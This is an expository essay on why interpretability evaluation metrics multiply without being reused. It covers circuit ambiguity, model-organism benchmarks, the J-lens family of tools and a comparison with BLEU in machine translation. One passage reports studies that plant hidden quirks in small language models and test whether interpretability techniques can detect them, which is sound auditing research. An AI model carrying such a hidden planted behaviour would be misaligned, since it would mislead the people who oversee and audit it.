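Researchers check an image classifier by comparing its answers with labels, so any two teams with the same labeled photographs will count the same mistakes. They can't check an explanation of a large model this way, because nobody has the correct explanation to compare it with. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* states that real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations, and that only simulated data can supply something resembling it.

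Metrics are hard to check for the same reason explanations are. Testing a faithfulness metric requires a collection of explanations already known to be true or false, to see whether the true ones get better scores.

### Substitutes for a right answer

One substitute for a known correct answer is a circuit that people worked out by hand, such as the one for the Mary-and-John task. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object that such circuits don't fully reproduce the model's behaviour, so they may not be the circuits the model actually uses. If an automatic method disagrees with the hand-made circuit, the method could be right.

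Artificial data are another option. A researcher who generates the data knows which features determine the label, but a model trained on them may have learned something else. Hooker and colleagues' linear model, for example, had good reason to use 12 features that were unrelated to the label. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore pairs its artificial data with networks whose weights the researchers set by hand. (SynthSAEBench gets around the problem by generating the activity itself, with no language model behind it.)

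*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends comparison with a random model as a sanity check. Failing a sanity check like this is a reason to doubt a metric, but a metric that passes may still reward the wrong explanation.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Even a complete record of a model's behaviour may not single out one explanation. For example, the logic function XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One circuit computes it by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether A is 1 without B, or B without A. Both circuits give the same output for every input, so the outputs alone can't show which circuit produced them.

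| A | B | At least one | Not both | Circuit 1 output | A without B | B without A | Circuit 2 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuits have identical outputs, so testing inputs and outputs can't distinguish them. Their intermediate columns differ, which suggests looking inside the network. But neurons hold numbers, and someone has to decide which numbers count as "on". Suppose a neuron adds A and B, giving 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four rows. The neuron computes "at least one" if anything above 0.5 counts as on, but "both" if the threshold is 1.5.

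Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how large this ambiguity can be. They trained a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR. They ran every possible sub-network on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each of these 85 circuits, they listed every way to interpret the neurons as logic gates that fit the activity, and found 535.8 interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each might be implemented. Both algorithms reached perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, with 159 perfect placements between them.

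These totals include near-duplicates, since two circuits that differ by one connection count separately. Still, picking the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either.

Larger networks were more ambiguous. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. The search skipped many of the larger circuits, so the true numbers are higher. But networks trained on several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. Large language models perform many tasks, so the growth with size may overstate their ambiguity.

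Méloux and colleagues tested one larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The researchers acknowledge that their findings may not apply to language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

Some recent evidence suggests that it doesn't disappear. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* with the answer "Scar" and the intermediate step "Simba". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. The model then preferred the intermediate step in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the values of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

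Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested every one. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neuron in common could each change the preference alone. This happened in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. It was more common when the model was initially unsure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for "unsure" after seeing some of the results. Yavuz also identified the separate groups from measured preferences and did not check them by having the model write out its answers.

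### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Some of the salmon's brain regions seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested so many regions that some passed the statistical test by chance, and it hadn't corrected for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which comes from the same Grenoble laboratory as the XOR experiments, argues that interpretability has a similar problem and needs a statistical remedy. On this view an explanation is an estimate. A researcher chooses some questions about the model, such as what it would output if a certain neuron were off, and an explanation is good if it answers them correctly:

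L(e) = average over the questions q of D(the model's answer to q, the answer that e predicts)

Here e is the explanation and D measures the error. Many existing metrics fit this formula. For circuit faithfulness, the questions are about what the model outputs when only the circuit is running, and for interchange-intervention accuracy, they are about what happens after a swap. Two metrics may therefore rank explanations differently just because they average over different questions.

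In the paper's example, a model copies its input into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit is the set of neurons a researcher keeps, with the others fixed at 0.

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
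| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The usual faithfulness test covers only the first two columns, where all three circuits are perfect. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B. The forced values settle the choice, because only the circuit with both neurons matches the full model in every column. More generally, adding questions can rule out perfect explanations but never add any, which is a good technical reason to test an explanation with more than one metric. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

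The paper also proposes running the same analysis on random networks and counting how often they do as well as the trained one. If *r* out of *B* random networks match or beat it, the p-value is (1 + r) / (B + 1). Twenty random networks are enough for a significant result at the 0.05 level if none of them does, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

The paper tried this on probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The other layers also contain this information. The words themselves carry much of it, and it remains after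 passing through random layers, so a probe can find it even where the model hasn't computed it.

Comparing a trained network with random networks guards against false discoveries, but it can't show which metric is right. Researchers still choose the questions, and the paper acknowledges that they could choose ones that favour their own explanation. It requires only that they declare the choice. The comparison also doesn't help when several explanations fit the trained network equally well.

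### Different purposes

The right questions to ask about an explanation depend on what it is for. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses. Someone repairing a known fault needs a claim that an intervention could prove wrong. Someone looking for bad reasoning behind acceptable answers needs a finding that holds up on new kinds of input. Someone trying to anticipate failures needs an explanation that makes correct predictions.

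They give the example of a translation model that must pick a grammatical gender for "the doctor" in Spanish. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, a neuron that triggers the masculine form could mean "doctor" or "male", and every metric computed on similar data will score the two descriptions equally. Either description is good enough for predicting the model's output on such data, but an audit of bias has to distinguish them, because the model infers gender from profession only if the neuron means "doctor". The audit therefore needs a metric computed on data that includes female doctors or men who aren't doctors.

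Sometimes metrics should disagree. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* lists consistency as a property, meaning that two models with similar predictions get similar explanations. But if the models use different features to make those predictions, their explanations should differ, and a high consistency score would be a bad sign.

A dozen properties and a few uses might justify dozens of metrics, but not more than 400. For example, people who use explanations don't need one team to turn deleted pixels grey and another to turn them black.

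### An audit of unstated assumptions

If a metric is only as good as the assumptions behind it, papers ought to state those assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether ten well-known papers do, coding each on four points. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold before an experiment can single out one cause. For example, researchers who overwrite part of a model and see its answer change usually assume that they haven't activated another pathway that is normally dormant.

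| What they checked | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Whether the abstract makes a causal claim and gives a basis for it | 0 did both, 2 made an explicit claim without a basis, 8 only implied one |
| Whether the main text states the assumptions | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 in part, 4 not at all |
| Whether the paper tests if its claim could be false | 0 fully, 3 in part, 7 not at all |
| Whether a good score on a metric stands in for the assumptions | 5 yes, 3 in part, 2 no |

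The two papers that kept scores and assumptions apart were both about ways in which such methods fail.

Yavuz gives an example of why the last row matters. In a separate experiment on capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. The effect carried over to new questions, so the experiment was a success by the usual standards. But overwriting the 12 neurons with their values from other questions changed almost nothing, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on the neurons being on, but there was no sign that they held anything about a particular city.

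The audit is weak evidence about the field. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. Even if a quarter of all papers had a dedicated section on assumptions, a random sample of ten would contain no such paper about 6% of the time. The standard in the first two rows is also demanding, since a paper can discuss its assumptions well without giving them their own section.

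Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and report that none of the 30 has a dedicated section. However, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which don't show what sections a paper has. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers in which a metric stood in for the assumptions, depending on how they resolved the coders' disagreements. The coders' agreement on this was 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The audit shows that prominent papers often leave their assumptions for the reader to work out, but we can't tell from it how often.

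### Models with known mechanisms

Researchers can build a model whose true explanation they know in advance. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One program computes, at each position, what share of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", one layer marks each x (1, 0, 0, 1) and a later layer averages the marks up to each position (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2). Since the researchers know what each component does, they can check whether an interpretability method identifies its role correctly.

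Even when a known program determines what the model computes, researchers still have to decide what counts as part of the circuit, as Miller and colleagues found with this same program.

A more common objection is that success on such models may not carry over to trained ones. Tracr models are unusually tidy, with most weights set to zero and a reserved space for each variable. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a compressed version. A compressed sorting model still got nearly every answer right, but it encoded the numbers' positions differently, so the original program no longer described it exactly and some of the ground truth was lost. They recommend treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar".

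Gupta and colleagues tried a compromise with InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers, each trained to follow a known algorithm. During training, they repeatedly replace part of a model's internal activity on one input with its activity on another. The model's output must change as the algorithm's would if the swap affects a component assigned to one of the algorithm's steps, and must otherwise stay the same. The resulting weights look much more like an ordinary network's than Tracr's do, and ACDC, a circuit-finding method, also behaved more as it does on ordinary networks.

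On 16 of these models, ACDC found the true circuits significantly better than an older method, subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, which relied partly on hand-made circuits, had found the two about equal. Even with ground truth, the new result may not settle which method is better. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their training had left the models with very small gradients, which subnetwork probing relies on and ACDC doesn't, so subnetwork probing may have done worse because of how they built the test.

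That also weakens their claim that InterpBench is a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on it will also fail on large models. A method could fail on InterpBench because of the small gradients but do better on an ordinary model.

Other researchers have tested the objection more directly, using language models with a planted behaviour, so that they know what the model does but not how it does it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to show one of three quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turns to the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the quirk appeared about equally often, and then tried to detect it with four interpretability techniques. Success usually depended heavily on the training method, but the methods that made quirks easy to find often differed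 by quirk, technique or type of model. Quirks were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers.

One likely reason is that planting a behaviour in a model can damage the rest of it, as Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism*. Across 19 of the models from that study, the logit lens, a technique that translates a model's internal activity into words, tended to reveal the planted behaviour more readily in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76).

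Both studies give the objection solid support, although they used models with one or two billion parameters and tested techniques for finding behaviours, not metrics for scoring explanations. If the result depends on how researchers planted the answer, a good result on one set of purpose-built models is poor evidence about a model in which nobody planted an answer.

### Sharing an imperfect metric

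The lack of ground truth makes a new metric easy to defend. Its inventors can point to a real fault in the old one, and nobody can produce the true explanation that would show the new ranking to be wrong. Nobody can disprove the old ranking that way either, so both metrics remain defensible.

But researchers don't need the right metric in order to share one. They could agree on one fill colour and one number of deletions for the deletion test, and every paper's scores would then be comparable, even if the test was flawed. A known flaw would also do less harm, because one correction would apply to all the results. Lin and Liu point out that economists still argue over causal claims but have long expected one another to state the assumptions behind them. Not knowing the true explanation therefore accounts better for the arguments about metrics than for the number of metrics. Part of the answer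 must lie in what researchers gain by proposing their own.

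## What do researchers and their venues gain from a new metric?

A new metric can help a researcher show that a new method works, and it can also be a publishable result itself. Reusing an old metric gives the researcher only the first benefit. Reuse also makes scores comparable across papers, but that mostly helps readers and later teams. This is a plausible explanation for why metrics multiply, and many researchers in the field believe some version of it, but the evidence is mostly their testimony, with very few measurements.

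### Metrics that arrive with a method

In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) write that researchers introduce many metrics as "by-products" of their own explanation techniques, to show off the advantages of those techniques. Dembinsky and colleagues make the same observation, which carries some weight because their review covered hundreds of these papers, but neither source gives a count.

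The closest available data come from a survey of 617 papers by Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which 77% claimed a new explanation method and 17% a new metric. They don't report how many papers did both, so anywhere from none to all of the papers with a new metric might also have proposed a method. If the two were unrelated, about 13% of all papers would have done both (0.77 × 0.17).

In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) object to tests that keep the highlighted pixels, hide the rest and check whether the model's answer survives. Such tests check completeness, which means that the highlighted part is enough for the answer, but ignore soundness, which is roughly whether someone could find equally convincing highlights for a wrong answer. The researchers introduced metrics for both, along with a simple method that matched or beat earlier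 methods on those metrics.

A metric introduced with a new method can have decent controls. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik et al. trained SAEs to make the computation between latents sparse, and judged them partly by how sparse it became. They found less sparsity when they did the same on a language model with random weights, and they checked that the new SAEs preserved the original model's performance about as well as ordinary ones.

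Nobody seems to have counted how often a new method wins on the metric introduced in the same paper. That count alone would show little, because authors have little reason to publish a method that loses everywhere. A better study would compare each method's rank on its own metric with its rank on older ones, using the same models and data.

The wish to win doesn't fully explain why anyone would invent a metric, because the existing ones already offer so many chances. In one of the rankings by Klein and colleagues, a method called Score-CAM came first of 17 on a faithfulness metric that removes whole regions of an image, and sixteenth on sufficiency. Another method, occlusion, came second on Faithfulness Correlation and sixteenth on Pixel-Flipping. If a method's ranks on their 11 faithfulness metrics were random and independent, it would come first on at least one of them about half the time:

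1 − (16/17)¹¹ ≈ 0.49

Some of these metrics agree with one another, so the real chance for an average method is lower. But a team that only wanted a flattering score could often find one without inventing a metric. The motive that Wang and Wang describe therefore predicts selective reuse at least as well as it predicts new metrics.

Wang and Wang also give a more respectable reason for new metrics, which is that explanation methods have different goals. Suppose a model computes 2a + 3b, and the input is a = 1 and b = 4. One method reports how much each input contributed, 2 and 12, which add up to the output of 14. Another reports how sensitive the output is to each input, 2 and 3. Both describe the model correctly, but a metric that checks whether the attributions add up to the output will fail the second method for missing a target it never had. Someone who invents a method with a new goal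 may need a new metric to test it. (Wang and Wang call this adding-up property "completeness", the word that Gupta and Saunshi's team used for something else in the same year.)

### What conference reviewers reward

Researchers often suspect that reviewers prefer novelty. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask conferences to recognise evaluation design as a substantial contribution rather than as supporting material for a new method. Their request implies that reviewers undervalue such work, but their survey can't show this because it covers only accepted papers. Of those papers, 77% proposed new methods. If the same share of rejected papers did, reviewers had no preference, and most authors were already writing that kind of paper. To find out, someone would have to compare the acceptance rates for each kind of submission.

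Venues' written rules are less restrictive than the complaint suggests. NeurIPS told its reviewers in 2025 that originality doesn't require a new method, and that fresh insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. ICML publishes position papers, including the one by Moshkovitz and colleagues. Reviewers may not follow such rules, and neither example covers a paper that carefully applies someone else's metric and finds nothing surprising.

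A new metric can be a paper's main contribution. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) begins with a fault in the deletion test and its counterpart, insertion, which adds pixels instead of removing them. Both use only the order of the pixels, so two very different-looking heatmaps can get the same score if they rank the pixels identically. The paper then proposes three more metrics, one for how concentrated a heatmap is and two for how well its values track changes in the model's output. Hooker and colleagues and Rong and colleagues also published repaired metrics without an explanation method of their own to promote. The claim that metrics are by-products of methods doesn't explain these papers. A taste for novelty might explain them, but so might a wish to fix faulty metrics.

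Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the defence that inventing methods brings quick results, and that in deep learning, useful methods came long before the theory behind them. They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions improved and researchers converged on benchmarks, and that interpretability has no such signal. The reply is persuasive, but it makes novelty seem less likely to be the root of the problem. Deep learning researchers were also under pressure to publish something new, as were machine translation researchers, who still shared one metric for years.

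### Company sites and forums

Much mechanistic work first appears outside conferences. Anthropic's interpretability team published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) on its own website, Transformer Circuits. The paper describes a new tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, for reading the concepts a model is working with but hasn't written down. Its acknowledgments credit 23 named people and the company's interpretability team for feedback. Anthropic also asked for a public review, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which appeared on a forum. The reviewer thought the tool had found something significant, but warned that "it's easy to read too much into post-hoc analysis".

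Here the company chose who would check the work, rather than having a conference assign reviewers. But the site also had room for things conference papers often lack, such as interactive figures and a long appendix of comparisons. It accepts much rougher work as well. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced an improved lens in *Circuits Updates* that October, under a notice that readers should treat the results like remarks at a lab meeting.

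Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest trying out their documentation card at workshops first, because the relevant people are already there and feedback comes quickly.

On forums such as LessWrong, anyone can post and readers do the checking afterwards. They can be very good at it. In 2024, Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, complained about how papers report the damage an SAE does when it replaces a model's real activity with its reconstruction. A common score is loss recovered, where loss is the model's error at predicting the next token:

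loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with the SAE) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 3.0, replacing the activity with zeros raises it to 12.0, and the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 3.5. The score is high, at 8.5 / 9 = 94%, even though a rise from 3.0 to 3.5 can be a serious loss of ability. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original's computing power.

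A commenter posting as leogao agreed that the usual score "gives misleadingly big numbers" and supported converting the loss into computing power. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, found that conversion hard to do well and preferred to report the plain change in loss. He added, "I think we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality." So experts in the same thread agreed on the fault but preferred different replacements.

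Corrections like this one also spread poorly among researchers. Lan and colleagues argue that much of what researchers know about published results, including failed replications, sits in forum posts, social media threads, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers may never find it. Researchers who miss the correction will keep using the old score, while those who see it may choose either replacement. Lan and colleagues base their argument on experience and don't measure how much knowledge gets lost. There is also no comparison of how often work on company sites, on forums and at conferences reuses metrics.

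### Three lenses in four months

The J-lens makes a useful test case because two improved versions followed within about four months, and none of the three needed a conference reviewer's approval to appear. All three belong to a family of tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. With some simplification, they share one formula:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(A h))

Here h is the activity at one layer, norm rescales it, W is the model's final step, which gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The lenses differ in A. The original logit lens leaves the activity as it is. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) introduces the tuned lens, which trains A so that the output matches the model's final prediction. In the J-lens, A measures how a small change in the activity would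 change the model's last layer, at the same word or later ones, averaged over a thousand texts.

Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* gives the example of asking a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model can answer without writing "spider", but it presumably has to identify the animal first. A good lens should show "spider" somewhere in the middle layers.

Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts with a hidden step of this kind. They counted the hidden word as found if it was among a lens's top *k* words at any layer, and combined the results for different values of *k* into one score. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worst, scoring near zero on two of them. Removing the J-lens's direction for the hidden word also disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction, at least on multi-step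 questions.

The older test gave the opposite ranking. Belrose and colleagues had presented the tuned lens as more predictive than the logit lens. When Gurnee and colleagues measured how well each lens predicted the model's next token, the tuned lens came first and their own J-lens came last. They call this "a feature rather than a defect" because they wanted to see the steps leading to an answer. The tuned lens and the J-lens each won on the kind of test that fitted its purpose. The new test is easy to defend here, and readers can judge it for themselves because Gurnee and colleagues also published the results of the test their method lost.

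The forum post *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* presented the next version, the R-lens. It changes how the nudges travel back through the network, in order to reduce errors that build up on the way to the early layers. The post describes its tests as "similar in content" to those for the J-lens, but they differ in several ways.

| | Gurnee and colleagues | R-lens post |
|---|---|---|
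| Prompt sets | Six | Five |
| Models | Anthropic's Claude models | Open models |
| When a word counts as found | In the top *k* at any layer, for many values of *k* | In the top 10 at a given layer, averaged over layers |
| Score for removing a direction | Change in the model's output probabilities | Loss of accuracy on 30 questions |
| Test that swaps one concept for another | Yes | No |
| Rival lenses | Logit lens and tuned lens | J-lens, plus the logit lens when removing directions |

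The third row matters most. Given the words "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens only at layer 14. If the model has 40 layers and "Japan" stays in each lens's top 10 once it appears, the R-lens scores 39/40 = 0.98 and the J-lens 27/40 = 0.68. Under the earlier rule, which accepts any layer, both lenses succeed and might well tie.

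The new score is appropriate for a tool meant for early layers, but it also favours that tool. The R-lens beat the J-lens on every model except the smallest of each of two types, and the gap grew with model size. According to the post, most of the concepts show up later in the J-lens anyway, so the R-lens is mainly useful for following a computation from layer to layer, and less so for detecting whether a concept is present.

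Ayonrinde and Lindsey announced the third version, the J++ lens. It sorts the model's activity into clusters, measures a separate A for each, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the clusters giving poor results. It also adopts the R-lens's improvement and filters out meaningless words. According to the announcement, the J++ lens finds hidden steps more reliably than the other two "across our evals". The announcement doesn't name these evaluations and refers readers to a longer post, so on its own it doesn't show whether they match either earlier set. Lindsey also co-wrote the J-lens paper, so the new lens at least didn't come from a rival group with its own habits.

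The first two lenses therefore share the idea of a test and probably some of the material, but not the formula. Pressure from conference reviewers can't easily explain the change, although researchers who post on forums also care about their reputations and may later submit the work elsewhere. The R-lens's different aim explains part of it. By late November there was also a benchmark for such lenses, WorkspaceBench, which *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) recommends to anyone comparing them.

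Other people who tried the J-lens used their own tests. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that it lost to the logit lens in all 11 layers on Metric A. With the J-lens, the correct answer ranked 11,184th at the first layer and reached single digits only at the last. If the correct answer is the next token, this agrees with the J-lens paper, where the J-lens was also the worst at predicting it. But the post says the J-lens also lost "on the task its own theory says it should win". The cause probably wasn't too little text to fit the lens on, since the replication got much the same result with 30 sequences and with 150, and Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 were enough to beat both rivals on their own tests. GPT-2 is much smaller than Claude, though, so the disagreement could come from the model, the metric or both.

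### Two research communities

In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe trace some of the field's confusion to a social split. Language-processing researchers had studied the insides of neural networks for years before a separate group, with close ties to AI safety, formed around the name "mechanistic interpretability". Lan and colleagues cite this history and credit open online communities, including forums and chat servers, with many of the newer group's advances. People who read different outlets could easily miss each other's metrics, which may help explain why "faithfulness" has one family of formulas for circuits and another for word scores.

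The evidence for the split is historical, and nobody seems to have measured its effect on metrics. Counting citations between the two groups would be a start, although a paper can cite a metric without using it. Ideas do cross over. The R-lens gets its main improvement from layer-wise relevance propagation, which researchers developed for heatmaps about a decade earlier. The comparison with random models also moved from heatmaps to SAEs, though that took five years.

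Disagreement within each community is a bigger problem for this explanation. The seven circuit studies that Miller and colleagues compared all made different choices about ablation. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed mechanistic studies that explained the same behaviour in contradictory ways. A third study found each of them partly right, but the first two studies' methods had made their results impossible to compare directly. The split may explain why there are two separate traditions of measuring faithfulness, but not why neither has settled on a formula.

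### Missing code and other people's tests

Some metrics may go unused because they are inconvenient. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners how they had chosen an explanation method, about 53% mentioned ease of implementation or good documentation, 47% mentioned popularity, and only 29% mentioned rigorous research behind the method. The sample is small and the question was about methods, but people who choose methods this way probably choose metrics this way too. A metric without code is harder to adopt, and one of the surveys that Gipiškis and Kurasova reviewed found many such metrics.

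Sharing code seems to have worked well for lenses. Gurnee and colleagues released a program for fitting J-lenses, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* used it to produce J-lenses for eight models, each with a matching R-lens. Neuronpedia hosts an interactive version for open models. The method therefore spread as exact code within months. The evaluation prompts were public too, so missing material can't explain why the R-lens post scored its results differently.

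Scores are harder to reuse when the model is private. Petsiuk and colleagues could print an earlier paper's scores next to their own because both teams had the same trained networks. Nobody outside Anthropic can do that with the J-lens scores for Claude, because applying a lens requires access to the model's internal activity. Even with the original prompts and formula, an outside team has to use an open model and run every rival lens again.

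This takes time, and people leave things out. *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial chapter, tests the J-lens's readings on a model with 0.8 billion parameters, but says it doesn't repeat the causal experiments, the swaps or the comparison with the tuned lens. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* measures the overhead of running the lens while a model is writing, rather than the quality of the readings, so it needs a different metric. The overhead is close to zero if the lens only has to look for a small set of words.

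AI is making such follow-up work easier. For *J-space, open models*, Elie, an engineer who claims no expertise in the field, had Anthropic's model Fable help devise experiments on open models and then run them almost by itself. Elie says there would never have been time to do them by hand. The six experiments address new questions, such as when during training the structure detected by the J-lens forms, and whether it transfers between models. All six rely on one measurement of how nudging a layer affects the output, and none is a rerun of the published prompt tests. AI made it easier both to repeat old evaluations and to create new ones, and Elie was more curious about the new ones.

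## Do other fields invent metrics without reusing them?

Psychologists publish thousands of new measures a year and use most of them only a few times, so interpretability isn't unusual in that respect. Machine translation researchers also invent metrics that hardly anyone else uses, but for about two decades nearly all of them have reported the same metric, BLEU. The wish for novelty may explain why metrics multiply, but it can't by itself explain why interpretability has no metric that everyone reports, because machine translation researchers need something new to publish too.

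### How BLEU works

BLEU dates from 2002 and compares a machine's translation with one written by a person. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it computes the share of the machine's sequences that also occur in the human version. A sequence counts only as often as it occurs there, so a system gains nothing by repeating "the". The score combines the four shares:

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

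Here p₁ to p₄ are the shares, and b is a penalty for translations shorter than the human version (otherwise it is 1). Suppose the human translator wrote "the doctor arrived late at the clinic".

| Machine translation | One word | Two words | Three words | Four words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the physician got to the clinic late | 4/7 | 1/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0 |
| the clinic arrived late at the doctor | 7/7 | 5/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 0.54 |

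The first translation is correct but scores zero, while the second is nonsense and scores 0.54. In practice, researchers add up the matches over a whole test set before computing the shares, and usually multiply the result by 100. Pooling the matches reduces the effect of some chance results in individual sentences, but BLEU still doesn't count synonyms as matches.

According to the thesis *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), BLEU spread because it is easy to compute, works for any language, and lets researchers compare systems across papers.

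### One metric in nearly every paper

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, read 769 papers comparing translation systems, published at the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them. That share stayed about the same throughout, but reliance on BLEU alone grew. Over the whole period, 74.3% of the papers used no other metric and no human evaluation, compared with 82.1% in 2019 and 2020.

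In the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics and showed that they matched human judgements better than BLEU. About 89% of these never appeared in another translation paper at those conferences. Only two, RIBES and chrF, appeared in more than two papers.

Interpretability lacks a count like this, which tracks the use of named metrics in later work. But Marie and colleagues counted metrics by name and ignored variants, so the papers in the 98.8% didn't necessarily all run the same calculation.

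Two newer counts cover the years since, and both include COMET, a neural metric introduced in 2020 that compares meaning as well as wording. For *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2025) inspected papers from two conferences by hand. For *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the metrics from papers at four conferences.

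| Count | Translation papers | Years | Papers with BLEU | Papers with COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie and colleagues | 769 | 2010–2020 | 98.8% | Not reported |
| Cavalin and colleagues | 345 | 2020–2023 | 98.8% | 10.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | About 850 | 2020–2025 | 81.5% | 151 papers, or at least 18% |

The lower figure for BLEU in the last row may not be a real decline, because the three teams selected papers differently and language models make mistakes when they extract such details. COMET's rise is more believable. It has been the second most common translation metric every year since 2022, but BLEU was still ahead of it in 2025.

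### Testing the proposed causes

Reviewers in machine translation sometimes enforced reuse. Marie and colleagues cite a 2017 conference reviewer who was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported another metric, METEOR, but not BLEU. They quote only this review, so it isn't clear how common the pressure was. Still, an author who left BLEU out risked a complaint, and that doesn't seem to be true of any faithfulness metric.

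Machine learning researchers in general also favor new methods but reuse datasets heavily. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined which datasets researchers used between 2015 and 2020. Within most tasks, researchers concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets, and a small number of elite institutions had introduced many of the popular ones. Datasets are not metrics, but many interpretability papers appear at the same conferences as the papers that reuse these datasets, so a general preference for novelty at those conferences doesn't prevent researchers from sharing a standard of evaluation.

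The lack of ground truth doesn't explain the difference well either. Translation has no single right answer, as the two sentences about the doctor show. Disentanglement research has right answers, and its metrics multiplied anyway. Researchers in this field try to train networks whose internal numbers each track one factor of an image, such as an object's colour or position. They mostly test these networks on artificial images, so they know the true factors. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and compared six metrics. Five of the metrics mostly agreed, though how strongly depended on the dataset. Knowing the true factors didn't settle which metric to use, because researchers could still disagree about what counts as a good match, for instance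 whether one factor may be spread over several numbers.

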